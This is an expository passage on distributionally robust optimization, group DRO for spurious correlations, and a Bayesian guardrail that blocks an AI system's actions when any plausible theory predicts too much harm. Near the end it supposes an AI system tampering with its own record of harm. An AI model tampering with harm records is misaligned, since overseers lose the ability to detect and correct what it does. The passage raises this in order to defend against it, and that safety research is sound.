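Setting f = loss/λ and multiplying by λ gives an upper bound for every λ, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case, so the user can search over one number instead of over distributions.

A distribution in a KL ball can't give positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the reference, since the divergence would be infinite. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) calls this a well-known shortcoming. If the shop centres the ball on its past sales, the worst case never includes a level of demand that the shop hasn't seen. Reversing the divergence, to KL(P̂ ‖ P) ≤ r, removes this restriction. With r = 0.01, distributions in the reversed ball can give a total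 probability of up to about 1% to outcomes that the reference rules out (own calculation).

A Wasserstein ball measures distance by how far probability has to move, so it can include new outcomes near the observed ones. If the largest of 100 measurements is 3.5, moving it to 4 gives a distribution at most 0.5/100 = 0.005 away from the sample. A radius of 0.005 therefore allows a 1% chance of a value of 4 (own calculation). According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a ball with a radius of zero contains only the sample distribution, while a large enough ball contains every distribution that puts all its probability on one outcome, which brings back robust optimization. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) favors Wasserstein balls over KL balls for rare events.

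The dual formula for a ball of radius ε around n observations z₁ to zₙ is

minimum over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of [ loss(z) − λ × distance(z, zᵢ) ] }.

In the shop's case, a small ball around past demand lowers the worst-case profit by 4ε for every reasonable order. The ball therefore makes the shop's profit estimate more cautious but doesn't change its best order (own calculation).

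Users can also combine the three kinds of set. For example, *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) allows a different kind for each component of a single problem.

### What a ball does to a small probability of harm

Suppose the loss is 1 if an action causes harm and 0 otherwise, so that the expected loss is the probability of harm. If the model predicts a probability p, the worst case in a KL ball is the largest q for which

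q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

The table shows this bound for two radii (own calculation).

| Predicted probability of harm | Worst case, radius 0.01 nats | Worst case, radius 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% | 3.7% |
| 0.001% | 0.23% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound is always more cautious than the model, which suits a safety check. It raises small probabilities by the largest factors, because increasing a tiny probability adds little divergence. But if the model assigns a harm zero probability, that probability stays zero at any radius.

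The laboratory's model, whose variance was too small, put the chance of a measurement above 4 at 0.003% instead of 2.3%. The true distribution is 0.81 nats from the closest candidate. A KL ball around that candidate, just large enough to contain the true distribution, gives an upper bound of 11% on this chance, about five times the true value. The next table compares this bound with those from the other two kinds of set, also made just large enough to contain the true distribution (own calculation).

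| Ambiguity set | Bound for a value above 4 | Bound for a value above 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean and variance | 20% | 5.9% |
| KL ball, radius 0.81 | 11% | 2.7% |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.80 | 28% | 13% |
| True probability | 2.3% | 0.003% |

All three bounds are safe, but for the rarer event they are at least 800 times too high. An ambiguity set includes every distribution that meets its condition, and some of these put far more probability on the harm than the true distribution does.

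Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Hu and Hong (2013) that limiting a worst-case probability over a KL ball is the same as setting a stricter limit on the model's own probability. If a check blocks actions whose worst-case probability of harm is above 1%, a radius of 0.01 amounts to a threshold of 0.16% on the model's prediction. With a radius of 0.1 the threshold is about 1 in 6 million, and with the 0.81 that the laboratory needs it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸ (own calculation), which would block practically everything. A ball of fixed radius also keeps the model's ranking of actions by probability of harm, so if the model gives the more dangerous of two actions a lower probability of harm, that action's worst-case probability is lower too.

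### How to choose the radius

A modeler who centers the ball on observed data can choose a radius that covers sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use a Wasserstein ball and show that under mild assumptions the problem becomes a finite convex program, often a linear one, which standard software can solve. They also give guarantees for finite samples. If the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the true expected loss of the chosen decision is no higher than the worst-case expected loss over the ball.

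When each observation has many components, it takes a lot of data to shrink an ambiguity set that must contain the whole distribution. For d > 2 components and n observations, the required radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data when d is 10 (own calculation). *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) shows that the radius can shrink faster when groups of components are independent of one another.

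A user who only wants an upper confidence limit for one expected loss can use a much smaller ball, which doesn't have to contain the whole distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Lam (2019) that, for the reversed KL ball around the sample, a radius that shrinks like 1/n gives the least conservative limit with the desired confidence in large samples.

These guarantees apply to new data from the same source as the old. Kuhn and colleagues assume a shared source throughout their account of the statistical theory and leave out work on data whose distribution changes. They also describe the statistical properties of DRO as underexplored.

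### Worst cases near a model or a posterior

Economists and Bayesian statisticians have used the same mathematics to protect against wrong models. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed it for macroeconomics, building on control theory. In one version of their approach, known as multiplier preferences, an imaginary opponent may choose any distribution but pays a penalty for moving away from the model:

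maximum over P of { average_P[loss] − θ × KL(P ‖ model) } = θ log average_model[ exp(loss/θ) ].

The worst-case distribution is proportional to the model's probability times exp(loss/θ). It shifts weight toward outcomes with high loss, because the loss has the opposite sign from the one it has in generalized Bayes.

Every fixed penalty corresponds to some radius, but that radius depends on the problem. With a loss of 1 for harm, the penalty that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.82% multiplies the odds of any harm by 8.2. It raises a probability of 0.001% only to 0.008%, while a fixed radius of 0.01 raises it to 0.23%. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the loss. If the harm is twice as bad, the penalty multiplies the odds by 68, but the worst-case probability within a fixed radius doesn't change (own calculation).

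*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) applies the idea after an ordinary Bayesian analysis. The user draws a sample from the posterior and gives each draw a weight proportional to exp(λ × loss), where a larger λ corresponds to a larger KL ball. For a ball of small radius r, the worst expected loss is roughly the ordinary expected loss plus √(2r) times the standard deviation of the loss, so the method penalizes actions whose losses vary more.

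This matters in their example of whether to fund a vaccine, which uses invented figures. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss varied more, and even a very small ball made vaccination preferable. Watson and Holmes also tried random changes to the model instead of the worst ones, and the status quo remained more likely to be the better choice. The two methods can thus recommend different actions from the same posterior.

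Their second example is breast cancer screening. In the original model, the best schedule started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. A small KL perturbation favoured starting at 55. However, the schedules had similar expected losses, so choosing the wrong one would increase the expected loss only slightly. Watson and Holmes separate the question of which action is best from the question of how well it performs, because a small change in the model can alter the best action without much affecting its performance.

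They recommend building the ball only around the quantities that affect the loss. In the laboratory example, a ball needs a radius of 0.81 nats to include the whole true distribution. If the loss depends only on whether a measurement is above 4, a radius of 0.13 is enough for the bound to reach the true 2.3% (own calculation). Using the smaller radius makes the decision much less conservative, provided that one can find it.

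A ball around a posterior also can't give positive probability to a theory whose prior probability was zero, and it protects less as the posterior concentrates. In the accident example, where the posterior favours a rate ten times too low, raising the forecast to the true rate takes a radius of 0.18 nats after 10,000 trials with one accident, and 4.5 nats after 100,000 trials with ten accidents (own calculation). With a fixed radius, the worst-case forecast would soon be almost as low as the posterior's.

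### What a radius in nats means

Watson and Holmes consider the choice of the KL radius an open problem. In 1989, McCulloch proposed making the numbers more intuitive by translating them into coins. A divergence of 0.01 nats is like using a coin with a 57% chance of heads to describe a fair one. At 0.1 nats the chance of heads is 71%, and at the laboratory's 0.81 nats it is 95% (own calculation). The scale helps with comparisons, but the user can't determine from it how wrong a particular model is.

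Hansen and Sargent choose the radius using detection errors, the mistakes a statistical test makes when it uses the available data to tell the model from the alternative. They pick a radius at which these mistakes would still be fairly frequent. For a shift in the laboratory's mean, 100 measurements and a 10% error rate give a radius of 0.033 nats. The bound on the probability of a measurement above 4 is then 0.74%, a third of the true probability (own calculation). The true distribution is outside the ball because 100 measurements would easily reveal that the variance is wrong. The method therefore assumes that the user has already found and fixed the errors that can be detected in the data.

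*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) argues that KL neighbourhoods are difficult to calibrate because they are so abstract, and that users can probably only do it case by case. It suggests setting limits on some quantity of interest, or keeping only posteriors that can predict the actual data.

### Bayesian ambiguity sets

Other methods use the posterior to place the ambiguity set. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) puts a KL ball around each candidate distribution, finds the worst expected loss in each ball, and averages these losses with posterior weights. In its experiments, this method did better than using a Wasserstein ball around the data when the true distribution belonged to the model, and worse when it didn't.

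This average isn't itself a worst case over a single set. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) therefore uses the posterior to define one set, and obtains simple formulas for many common models. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, describe two versions. One is a KL ball around the predictive distribution, and the other contains every P for which

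average over the posterior of KL(P ‖ candidate) ≤ ε.

Both inherit the faults of the posterior. Dellaporta and colleagues show this with a normal model and data containing 20% outliers, which pull the posterior away from the true distribution and towards a made-up distribution with a larger mean. The average divergence is 0.42 for the true distribution but only 0.17 for the made-up one. Any set of this kind large enough to include the true distribution therefore also includes the made-up one, and the decision-maker has to allow for it.

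Their repair changes both the posterior and the distance. In the simplest case, it repeatedly reweights the observations at random, much as in the loss-likelihood bootstrap, and finds the closest candidate each time. It then averages these candidates' forecasts and puts a ball around the average. The new distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, over a chosen class of smooth functions. Outliers have limited influence on it. In the example, the true distribution is now closer than the made-up one, at 0.55 against 0.65.

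They tested the method on Scarf's stock problem, with a cost of 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. Each experiment used 20 observations and 100 repetitions. In one experiment, demand had two peaks but the model assumed a normal distribution. The ordinary posterior settled between the peaks, so the older Bayesian sets needed a very large radius and led to costly decisions. The robust method did much better than those sets, but an MMD ball around the data, which uses no model, was just as competitive. With one product, the model-free ball had a slightly lower average cost for most small radii, while the robust method's costs varied less. With five products, the model-free ball was somewhat better on both measures.

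In another experiment, with 10% or 20% of the training data contaminated, the robust method had the best combination of average cost and variability. Without contamination, the older Bayesian sets did better. The results were similar for a portfolio of five assets with 100 observations, where contamination harmed every method except the robust one. The robust method takes more computing time.

The contamination experiments used clean test data, so ignoring the outliers was correct by design. As with the robust losses for the drilling data, ignoring them would be a mistake if they were real dangers. The ball can still allow for rare disasters. With a Gaussian kernel, a common way to define the smooth functions, a ball of radius 0.2 includes distributions that give a 14% chance to a disaster that never occurred in the data (own calculation). For very bad outcomes, too much caution is a more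 likely problem than too little.

### Sampling error and structural error

The main objection to using these guarantees for safety is that they mostly concern sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and its source. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), for instance, presents the method as protection against sampling errors. A wrong model also has a structural error, which doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

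The laboratory example shows the effect of confusing the two. If the laboratory's model were right, the true distribution would be within 1.92/n nats of the fitted one in 95% of samples. With 100 measurements this radius is 0.019, and the bound on the probability of a value above 4 is 0.48%, nearly five times too low. With 10,000 measurements the radius is 0.00019, and the bound is 0.02%, more than 100 times too low (own calculation). More data make the bound worse because the radius shrinks around a fitted distribution that is still wrong.

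Dellaporta and colleagues separate the two errors explicitly. With high probability, the MMD between the true distribution and their forecast is at most

(distance from the truth to the closest candidate) + (sampling term of order 1/√n).

If the radius is at least this large, the worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost. The user can calculate the sampling term but doesn't know the distance to the closest candidate. They say the result can guide the choice of radius if the user can approximate that distance reasonably well. When contamination is the only fault, the gap between their forecast and the clean distribution is at most four times the contaminated share plus twice the sampling term, so the user needs only an upper limit on that share.

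With enough data, one can estimate structural error by comparing the fitted model with the sample, or avoid it by centring the ball on the sample. But neither method helps if the system will operate in conditions where nobody has collected data, and a good overall fit doesn't establish the probability of a harm too rare to appear in the sample. In both cases the radius is a judgement about how wrong the model might be, and the 95% confidence from sampling theory doesn't apply to it.

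The judgement is easier when it concerns something more concrete than nats. For example, if an analyst believes that only the proportions of known groups in the population will change, the ambiguity set needs to contain only mixtures of those groups, as in worst-group training. This excludes many of the implausible distributions that make a general ball so conservative.

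## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds: training for the worst group

Photographs of ducks usually have water in the background, so a program can often recognize a duck from the background alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. The program has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

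A program that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every mismatched one (own calculation). Ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all images, produced a network that partly shared this fault. It was right on 97.3% of new images when the groups were in the same proportions as in training, but on only 60.0% of the group it did worst on. The table shows the four groups and the accuracies that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for another network trained the ordinary way, which had the same average accuracy.

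| Group | Training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a network could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

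Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested, assumes that future images will come from the same four groups in unknown proportions. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The problem is therefore

minimize over networks θ: the maximum, over groups g, of the average loss of θ in group g.

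This set extends much further than a typical divergence ball, but only in a few directions. A KL ball around the training images must have a radius of 4.4 nats to include a distribution made up only of waterbirds on land. A ball that large would also include distributions that put all their probability on any other 56 images, such as blurred or mislabelled ones (own calculation).

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high:

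1. Give each group a starting weight.
2. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training image from it.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss on the image), then rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that image, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the weights start out equal, and the loss stays at 2 in one group and 0.1 in the other three. After 100 draws from each group, the first group's weight rises from 25% to 69% (own calculation). Training takes less than 5% longer than usual. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks like 1/√T after T steps if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is not the case for neural networks.

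### When the network already fits every training image

Large networks can fit all their training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, partly by memorizing them. If a network gives every correct label a probability of 0.999, the average log-loss in every group is 0.001, so the largest group loss is also 0.001. The worst-case objective can then fall almost no further, and the group weights hardly change, even if the network misclassifies many new images of waterbirds on land.

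Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to keep the network from fitting every training example. They either penalized large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual or stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table shows the accuracy in the worst group of Waterbirds.

| Settings | Ordinary, training images | Ordinary, new images | Group DRO, training images | Group DRO, new images |
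|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

When a network can't fit every image, ordinary training fits the rare group poorly because errors there add little to the average loss. Group DRO limits those errors by training for the worst group. Average accuracy on new images was between 93% and 98% in all six cases, so it would not have revealed that one network classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly.

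The other two data sets show the same pattern. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The strong penalty raised this accuracy to 86.7% for group DRO and lowered it to 37.8% for ordinary training. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was less than a point higher than ordinary training's with standard settings and about 12 points higher with early stopping.

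Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points with standard settings, so Sagawa and colleagues' conclusion that it brings no improvement without stronger regularization is too strong for this dataset. Perhaps the group weights influenced what the network learned before the training losses vanished.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, the added term is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land (own calculation), so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4%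 with group DRO and 63.7% with ordinary training.

### Throwing images away, or retraining one layer

Much simpler methods did nearly as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) subsampled every group to the size of the smallest and then trained as usual. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images (own calculation), yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in the same study. Subsampling also depends much less on regularization. With only weak regularization, it lost an average of 1.5 points across four data sets, while group DRO lost 10.3.

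Group DRO was better on MultiNLI, at 78.0% against 68.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the misleading words appear in only a small share of the sentences, so balancing the groups discards a lot of useful data to remove a weak clue.

Their ordinary network, with settings chosen for worst-group accuracy, reached 85.5% on Waterbirds. Other studies report between 60% and 75% for ordinary training, so tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Claims of large gains over ordinary training therefore deserve some suspicion.

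In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether ordinary networks fail to learn what birds look like, or learn it but don't use it. They tested an ordinary network on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the original images, so the network could recognize the birds but relied too much on the background.

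Their repair keeps the trained network except for its last layer, which combines the features into a decision. They fit a new last layer to held-out images with equal numbers from each group, which takes minutes. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly better than the 91.4% of group DRO. It was about level with group DRO on CelebA and three points lower on MultiNLI.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the new last layer learns directly from the validation set, which contains roughly 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set (own calculation). The validation set has 1,199 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Sagawa and colleagues deliberately put half of its waterbirds on land. But the extra data can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier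 Retraining on Independent Splits*, retrained the classifier on a separate part of the training set and also reports results that compare well with group DRO.

Retraining the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report that earlier layers sometimes do discard information, and that using features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The bird networks also started from weights trained on a large collection of other photographs, which probably helped them learn what birds look like.

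### Finding the rare group without labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that such labels are often unavailable. Liu and colleagues try to do without them by training twice. They briefly train an ordinary network, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a second network on data in which those images appear many times. On Waterbirds, the first network got 87.5% of the waterbirds on land wrong. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training images. The second network reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst group.

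One alternative, a form of DRO without named groups, minimizes the average loss on the fraction of images with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9%. The set of high-loss images changed throughout training, and waterbirds on land never made up more than about a tenth of it.

Both methods still needed group labels to choose their settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of training twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. About 120 labelled validation images were enough on Waterbirds, but somebody has to know which groups to label. Idrissi and colleagues, who also used group labels for tuning, found that training twice did no better on Waterbirds than a well-tuned ordinary network.

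This dependence on group labels persists. Of the eight comparison methods in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), only three use no group labels at all, and one of those is ordinary training.

### Blond men with glasses

All these tests change the proportions of the groups but leave the images within each group much the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) changed the images within the rare group. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in the training images but wore them in the test images. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were ducks and other waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test. They also rotated the images in the rare group of a data set of coloured digits.

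Their own method allows for such changes by putting a Wasserstein ball around each group, which can include images that nobody has collected. The method measures distance between the network's internal features rather than between pixels. The ball's radius is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the group, so the ball around the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times as wide as the one around the landbirds on land (own calculation). During training, the algorithm shifts each image's features within the ball to raise the loss, then updates the group weights as in group DRO.

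The table gives worst-group accuracy with and without the change. The unchanged Waterbirds figures are for a version that corrects three mislabelled species.

| Data set | Group DRO, unchanged | Group DRO, changed | Jo and colleagues, unchanged | Jo and colleagues, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

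Group DRO handled the seabirds well but lost 30 points on the men with glasses, even though its average accuracy on CelebA fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. The wider ambiguity set helped in all three cases but still lost 18 points on CelebA. The failure of group DRO is better established than the size of the improvement from the wider set, because Jo and colleagues designed both the method and the tests and ran each experiment only three times.

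Naming more groups helps only while each group has enough examples. Sagawa and colleagues split CelebA into 64 groups by replacing the label for men with one for lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, and group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original four groups. But if a second misleading clue matched the bird in 95% of images, independently of the background, about three of the 56 waterbirds on land would contradict both clues (own calculation). *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same objection to group methods, and adds that the examples in a small group represent its variety poorly even when they are given more weight.

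Group DRO can't compute a loss for a group that has no training images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares methods that don't use group labels on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matches its background. On this version, worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% with ordinary training and from 73.1% to 58.0% with the method that targets high-loss images.

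### What a safety check could rely on

Worst-group accuracy on new images gives a useful guarantee. If a network classifies at least 91% of the images in every group correctly, it also classifies at least 91% of any mixture of those groups correctly. For a world model, the groups might be combinations of harmful or harmless actions with familiar or unfamiliar surroundings. The guarantee would still hold if harmful actions in unfamiliar surroundings became much more common, but it would not cover new kinds of harm or surroundings unlike those in the sample.

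Balancing the groups also changes the predicted probabilities. If 1% of recorded actions cause harm and the developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, the predicted odds of harm rise by a factor of 99. An action with a true 1% chance of harm then gets a prediction of 50% (own calculation). Overestimating harm is the safer error, but a guardrail that used these predictions uncorrected would block many harmless actions.

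If a network classified 56 new photographs of waterbirds on land without a mistake, one could be 95% confident that its error rate in that group was below 5.2%. Low training loss gives no comparable assurance, since the ordinary network made no mistakes on its 56 training images from that group but misclassified 40% of the new ones. To show with the same confidence that a model misses fewer than one in 1,000 harmful actions of some kind, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 new examples of that kind without a miss (own calculation).

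## Blocking harmful actions in a simulated bandit: a guardrail built on Bayesian theories

Testing a model on known groups shows how often it misses familiar kinds of harmful actions, but a guardrail must judge each action as an AI system proposes it, including actions unlike any tested before. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that keeps a posterior over theories of the world. It rejects an action if any still-plausible theory predicts too much harm, even when the average forecast looks safe.

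### World model, specification and verifier

The guardrail is part of a larger proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they argue that developers of powerful AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must. They say tests alone can't provide these guarantees, because testers may overlook serious failures and the results hold only for conditions like those of the test. A million safe miles in a self-driving car, for instance, may stop being good evidence once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

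The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For example, people are hard to predict, so the model may list a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check all of them.

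Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. They place a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom, and a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics near the top. The guardrail uses a learned distribution over causal theories, which ranks between the two.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. By their formula, if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps (own calculation). The reply is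 reasonable, but the formula requires a value for ε, and a learner with a misspecified model usually has no way to find one.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the posterior over theories as its world model. Its specification is a yes-or-no variable called harm, and theories may differ on both what counts as harm and what causes it. Their paper focuses mainly on the verifier, which compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with a threshold.

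### The cautious theory, with independent data

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea by imagining a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the available data, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could go against the right member. If the committee instead acts on the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the danger. Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the guardrail also has to take their posterior probabilities into account.

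When the observations are independent draws from one distribution, a simple rule is enough. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and the probability of harm it predicts is the bound.

The proof uses the fact that with enough independent data, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability and keeps it. From then on,

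posterior(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true).

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than the true one, and the right one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(true) shows that the cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

The proof doesn't give the amount of data needed, which can be large when harms are rare. Suppose the true accident rate is 1 in 10,000 and a rival theory puts it at 1 in 100,000. If the rival starts out 100 times as probable as the true theory, its product of probability and accident rate is larger until it is less than ten times as probable. This takes about 16,000 trials on average, and until then the bound is ten times too low (own calculation). The user can't tell when this period is over without knowing which theory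 is true.

### A floor under the true theory

An AI system that acts on what it has learned doesn't produce independent data, because its earlier observations influence its later actions. Bayesian updating then isn't guaranteed to single out the true theory. Another theory may make the same predictions about every action the guardrail allows and differ only about the blocked ones, so no further evidence would distinguish the two.

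Bengio and colleagues therefore use a weaker fact, which holds for any kind of data. The true theory's posterior probability may fall but is unlikely ever to fall very far. To prove this, they track the inverse of that probability, which is large when the true theory looks implausible.

Write p\*(z) for the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) for the average forecast of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by p\*(z)/m(z), so

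new inverse = old inverse × m(z)/p\*(z).

The observation comes from p\*, so the expected value of the ratio is the sum of p\*(z) × m(z)/p\*(z), which is the sum of m(z) over the observations that are possible under the true theory. This sum is at most one, so the inverse posterior doesn't rise in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

For the coin, suppose the candidate probabilities of heads are 0.6 and 0.3, with equal priors, and 0.6 is true. The inverse of the true candidate's posterior probability starts at 2. Heads lowers it to 1.5 and tails raises it to 2.75. Since heads has a 60% chance, the expected value of the inverse after one flip is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 2, the same as at the start (own calculation).

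A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 completes the argument. If a quantity is never negative and doesn't rise in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Otherwise an investor could buy a share at that price, wait for it to multiply by k, and profit on average from a share whose price isn't expected to rise. Setting k = 1/δ gives the result:

with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × its prior.

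With a uniform prior on 1,024 theories, each has a prior probability of about 0.001. For δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. There is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior probability never falls below this floor, no matter how the system's actions depend on what it has seen.

In general the floor can't be any higher. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and assigns a particular first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival assigns it 100%. If the two theories make the same predictions afterwards, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.05% and stays there (own calculation).

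### Which theories to keep

The floor gives a bound on the probability of harm, but a poor one. The true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior, so the true probability of harm is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted probability of harm, divided by that floor. With 1,024 theories and δ = 0.05, dividing by the floor means multiplying by 20,480. A theory with a posterior of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm is then enough to push the bound above 1, which makes it uninformative (own calculation).

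A better method is to drop the least probable theories and take the highest predicted harm among the rest. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and adds up the probabilities from the top. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, itself included. (This α is unrelated to the one in coarsening.) The total never exceeds one, so the guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is at least α. Therefore, if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the retained set contains the true theory at all times. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the highest harm predicted within the set is at least the true harm.

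The table gives an invented example with four theories (own calculation).

| Theory | Posterior | Share of running total | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 38% | 2% |
| C | 15% | 16% | 30% |
| D | 5% | 5% | 80% |

With α = 0.2, the guardrail keeps A and B, and the bound is 2%. Lowering α to 0.1 adds C and raises the bound to 30%, and lowering it to 0.04 adds D and raises the bound to 80%. The average forecast is 9.6%, so a guardrail that blocked actions with an average forecast above 10% would allow this action. If D is true, only the bound at α = 0.04 is valid.

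The retained set resembles the ambiguity sets of distributionally robust optimization, but it includes theories based on their posterior probability rather than their distance from a reference distribution. A theory that differs greatly from the most probable one can therefore stay in the set as long as the data haven't ruled it out.

The guardrail can also help when a system might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose the harm variable means that harm has occurred in one theory, and that somebody has recorded harm in another. Both theories make the same predictions while the recording works, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before any evidence distinguishes the two.

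### Ten arms that can explode

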